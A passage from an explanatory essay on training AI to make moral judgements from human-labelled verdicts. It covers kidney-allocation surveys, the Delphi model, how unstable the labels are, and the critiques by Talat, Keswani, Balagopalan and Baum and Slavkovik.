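- **Confusion.** They describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, she may have lost track of the others.

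For instance, suppose that 60% of people would pass over a slightly younger patient for a kidney because she has had skin cancer, but only 45% would after learning that the cancer is very unlikely to return. The corrected program would use the second figure and give her the kidney.

The idea is partly inspired by Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The idea is attractive because it holds people to their own standards. However, it is often unclear what counts as a correction. If participants change their verdict after seeing a photograph of a patient's children, the photograph may have informed or manipulated them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would ask whether participants see the new information as relevant, which helps, but people can be wrong about that too. Researchers also can't test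 the final predictions against the verdicts of perfectly informed and impartial people, because no such people exist, so they can only test the corrections one at a time.

The 2021 article presents a proposal and some early survey results, but no results from a corrected model. Most participants agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, but they disagreed about dependants and criminal records. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg intend the program as a second opinion. If its verdict differed from the surgeon's, the surgeon would have a reason to think again or ask an ethics committee, but would still make the decision.

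### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, could respond to almost any short description of an act. Its designers trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million examples of everyday situations labelled with moral judgements, without choosing features themselves. Many of the situations came from advice columns and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers supplied the judgements. There were far fewer than 1.7 million separate verdicts, because the designers included many of them several times in different wordings.

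Delphi classed acts as good, bad or a matter of discretion, and added a phrase such as "it's rude". Its verdicts could change with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matched the workers' judgements on 92.8% of new examples, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. That gap overstates Delphi's advantage, since GPT-3 reached 82.8% after seeing just 30 examples. On 259 situations to which the researchers had added complications, Delphi scored 88.7% and GPT-3 scored at best 75.4%.

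Delphi's mistakes were often strange. It allowed drum practice at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30, and it called genocide okay "if it creates jobs". The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and asked whether each group has each right. Delphi failed to agree in 1.3% of cases, most often for groups such as poor and homeless people. The figure fell to 0.2% when the question was whether each group *should* have the right, so the mistakes came partly from Delphi having learned how the world is rather than how it should be. Further training on corrected answers to the public's questions roughly halved the 1.3% figure.

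Other researchers used Delphi to steer characters in text-based games and to detect unsafe remarks by chatbots. In 2023, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues built ClarifyDelphi, which generates questions about missing details that could change the verdict. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues trained a model called Kaleido to list the values, rights and duties that are relevant to a situation, including ones that conflict. A revised account of Delphi appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

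By then, general chatbots could do much of what Delphi had done. In another 2025 study, Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Recent experiments, such as Kasat and colleagues' in 2026, mostly give dilemmas to these chatbots. But many chatbots also learn partly from labelled verdicts. In a common training method, people choose the better of two replies, and engineers fit a model to those choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, which was also used in the kidney study.

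### Verdicts that change

Some of the best evidence against these methods comes from researchers who helped develop them. In a 2024 paper, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, asked people who should get a kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average.

Suppose a woman has a settled view about a case but gives the opposite answer 15% of the time, because she is tired or misreads something. Even a program that predicted her view perfectly would match her answers only 85% of the time. If researchers asked her three times and took the majority as the label, it would match her settled view about 94% of the time, assuming that her slips are independent:

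0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

So repeating a question can correct for carelessness. It is less useful if she has no settled view, which was probably true of some participants, since changed answers were associated with slower and more difficult decisions. The coin-toss option is better for these cases because it lets people say that they don't favour either patient. Repetition can even produce a worse label if she has thought about the case and changed her mind. Her latest answer is then the best label, but a majority vote would choose her earlier one.

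### Reasoning that simple models miss

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Participants cared about different patient features and combined them in different ways. Some ignored most features to make a decision easier, while others gave each patient points. Ten used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more important at some levels than at others. Six were unsure of some of their verdicts, and four changed their opinions during the interview.

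Models that only add up weights handle thresholds badly. Suppose a man thinks that age is irrelevant until 60 and very important after that. He doesn't mind whether a 30-year-old or a 50-year-old gets a kidney, but he strongly prefers giving it to a 50-year-old over a 70-year-old. Both gaps are 20 years, so a model that gives every year of age the same weight has to treat them alike and will be wrong about at least one.

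Engineers could fix this by adding a feature for years over 60. They could also add terms for features that interact, as when a patient's children count in his favour unless he has abused them. But the number of possible terms grows quickly. Twenty features can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and people will answer only a limited number of questions.

Simple models may still predict the verdicts of a group. In Freedman and colleagues' results, scores calculated from three weights ranked the eight patients in the same order as the freely fitted scores. This is weak evidence, because every patient was either 30 or 70 years old, so the results could not show a threshold between those ages. But differences in how individuals reason may partly cancel out across a group.

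Keswani and colleagues think that a program should both get the verdicts right and reach them in roughly the way people do, and that people will otherwise have less reason to trust it. This matters more for a program that advises one surgeon than for one that breaks ties by public opinion. Twenty interviews can't show how common each way of reasoning is, and people may be mistaken about how they decide.

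### Describing and judging

People may label the same thing differently depending on whether they are describing it or judging it. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with photographs of dogs, clothes and meals, and with online comments. They asked some participants to describe each item, for example by saying whether a dog looked aggressive. They told others about a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats, and asked whether the dog broke it. The first group reported the forbidden feature more often than the second group said the rule was broken. The gap ranged from about 8% for clothes to about 20% for dogs. A program that learns from the descriptions to enforce the rule will therefore be harsher than people would be.

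This makes sense, because people who judge that a dog breaks the rule are in effect saying that its owner must give it up or move out. They may want to be surer first, or may consider what the rule is for.

Delphi's designers mixed the two kinds of label. One of their sources was social media posts that workers had marked as offensive or lewd, and the designers treated each mark as a verdict that writing the post was bad. But posting a lewd joke isn't necessarily wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that Delphi also mixed moral verdicts with other kinds of advice. It used "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee as a Mormon and for drinking coffee while pregnant.

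The obvious remedy is to ask people the question that the program must answer, as the kidney studies did. But people can show favouritism when they judge. Someone might excuse a spaniel for behaviour that she would report in a pit bull, and describing the two dogs separately could help expose this.

### Predicting a verdict and endorsing it

If the labels are stable and answer the right question, the program may accurately predict what people would say, but those people could be wrong. A program trained on the verdicts of American slaveholders, for example, might have predicted them perfectly. Talat and colleagues argue that such a program at best imitates the people who supplied the labels, at the time they supplied them.

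Jiang and colleagues, who designed Delphi, agree that predicting a verdict doesn't make it right, and say that they only wanted to describe people's moral views. Talat and colleagues reply that any program that gives moral judgements also creates and reinforces norms. Jiang and colleagues respond by pointing to the World Values Survey, whose researchers have asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981 and publish what most people think without telling anyone to agree.

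The comparison would be more convincing if Delphi, like a survey, had reported that, say, 70% of people think an act is wrong. Instead, it printed "It's wrong". The designers could have fixed this by printing percentages. But when Delphi steers a game character away from acts it labels as bad, no one sees a percentage, and somebody has decided to treat the prediction as a norm. Jiang and colleagues accept that people should decide whether and how to apply such predictions, so this criticism seems to apply to some uses of Delphi more than to Delphi itself.

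The two sides also disagree about what the average of many people's verdicts can show. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues say morality is different because nobody can measure the answer to a moral question. Jiang and colleagues take no position on whether moral truths exist, but suggest that if they do, averaging might approach them, as it does when people guess the number of marbles in a jar.

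Even if there are moral truths, averaging removes only some errors. Suppose each person's guess contains a personal error and an error that everyone shares. If the personal errors are independent, averaging 100 guesses typically reduces them to a tenth of their size but leaves the shared error unchanged. Talat and colleagues mention prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. More labels from those places would increase a program's confidence in prejudiced verdicts. Delphi's designers recognise this problem and think that principles of justice should constrain what a program learns from the public. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that moral theory must both draw on common sense and correct it.

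Talat and colleagues also object that a consistent ethics can't come from labels that contradict one another. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers start from conflicting intuitions too, and revise them until they fit together. This is a good defence of starting from conflicting labels, but someone still has to revise them, and Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi doesn't do this in the way philosophers require.

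### The choices inside an average

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that collecting verdicts moves moral commitments rather than removing them, often to places where they are harder to see. Researchers who collect verdicts often hope to avoid taking sides in moral philosophy, but someone still has to decide whose verdicts count, how to ask for them and how to combine them.

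In the kidney example, 57% of people would choose the younger heavy drinker over the older light drinker. Under majority rule, patients like the younger man would always get the kidney. If the hospital held a lottery weighted by the votes, the older man would have a 43% chance, and some people would think that fairer. If it took account of how strongly people feel, he might even have the better chance. Choosing between these methods is a moral decision that the labels can't determine.

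A formula can also hide disagreement. Suppose a third of people rank three patients in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three patients the same score, as if people were evenly divided about every pair.

Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a program that moderates a social media site and has to decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Suppose that, after weighing the girl's dignity, the photograph's historical importance and other considerations, the program gives 3 moral points to removing it and 4 to leaving it up. The program may do either if any positive score makes an option permissible, but it must leave the photograph up if only the highest-scoring option is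 permissible. So even when everyone agrees on the points, designers need a further moral rule to reach a verdict.

A defender of surveys can reply that every way of making policy has this problem. Freedman and colleagues note that committees often set the priorities in real kidney exchanges by ad hoc and opaque methods. A hospital that publishes its survey questions and its rule for combining the answers gives critics more to examine. Baum and Slavkovik accept that combining people's views can be useful, but they object to treating it as a substitute for moral argument. A hospital could meet much of that objection by publicly defending its choice of majority rule.

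### What classification leaves out

A classifier receives a case and returns a label. People who make moral decisions also do things before and after that.

A machine has to recognise that a choice raises a moral question. In the surveys, the researchers had already noticed the question and asked for a verdict. But Dennis Gioia, Ford's recall coordinator, failed at an earlier stage because he didn't see the fires as an ethical problem. A richer model could help somewhat with this. Delphi's category for matters of discretion was a small step, and Kaleido's lists of relevant values go further. The greater difficulty is that a model can't detect what isn't in its input, such as the loan applicant's hospital stay. An agent that can ask applicants questions could do better, as long as it doesn't raise so many false alarms that people ignore it.

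People can also look for further options. Baum and Slavkovik define a decision situation as one where a machine already has a finite list of options, and the kidney surveys offered two patients and sometimes a coin flip. Suppose a wife and a stranger both need a kidney, and each has a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. A survey about which of them should get the next available kidney would miss the possibility that each relative could donate to the other patient, saving both. Algorithms already find kidney exchanges that no person could find by hand, and language models can suggest options that nobody listed. People would still need to check these suggestions, because a program trained on verdicts about familiar options may misjudge a new one.

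In some dilemmas, every option involves doing something wrong. Suppose a surgeon has carelessly promised the next kidney to two patients. Whichever she chooses, she breaks a promise and owes someone an apology. A program that only picks a patient gives the same kind of output here as in an easy case. Its score doesn't distinguish the cases either, since people might be evenly divided because both choices are terrible or because both are fine. Designers can avoid this by having the program judge each option separately, so that it can label both as wrong. Delphi could do this because it usually judged one act at a time. Baum and Slavkovik think that a competent machine also needs a way to proceed when nothing is permissible, such as choosing the least bad option or asking for help. A machine could send the apology, but anyone who agrees with Véliz that valuing requires feeling would doubt that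 it regretted anything.

Finally, someone has to answer for the choice. Talat and colleagues observe that the workers who labelled Delphi's examples could each defend their own verdicts, but had no control over the new verdicts Delphi produced from them. Possibly none of them held the view it printed. A richer model could explain its verdicts better, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer models with recognisable features partly for this reason. But the patient who didn't get the kidney may also want someone who can admit a mistake, put it right where possible and accept blame, which better predictions don't provide. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surgeon can do this because he makes the final decision, but only if he is alert enough at 3 a.m. to disagree with the program.
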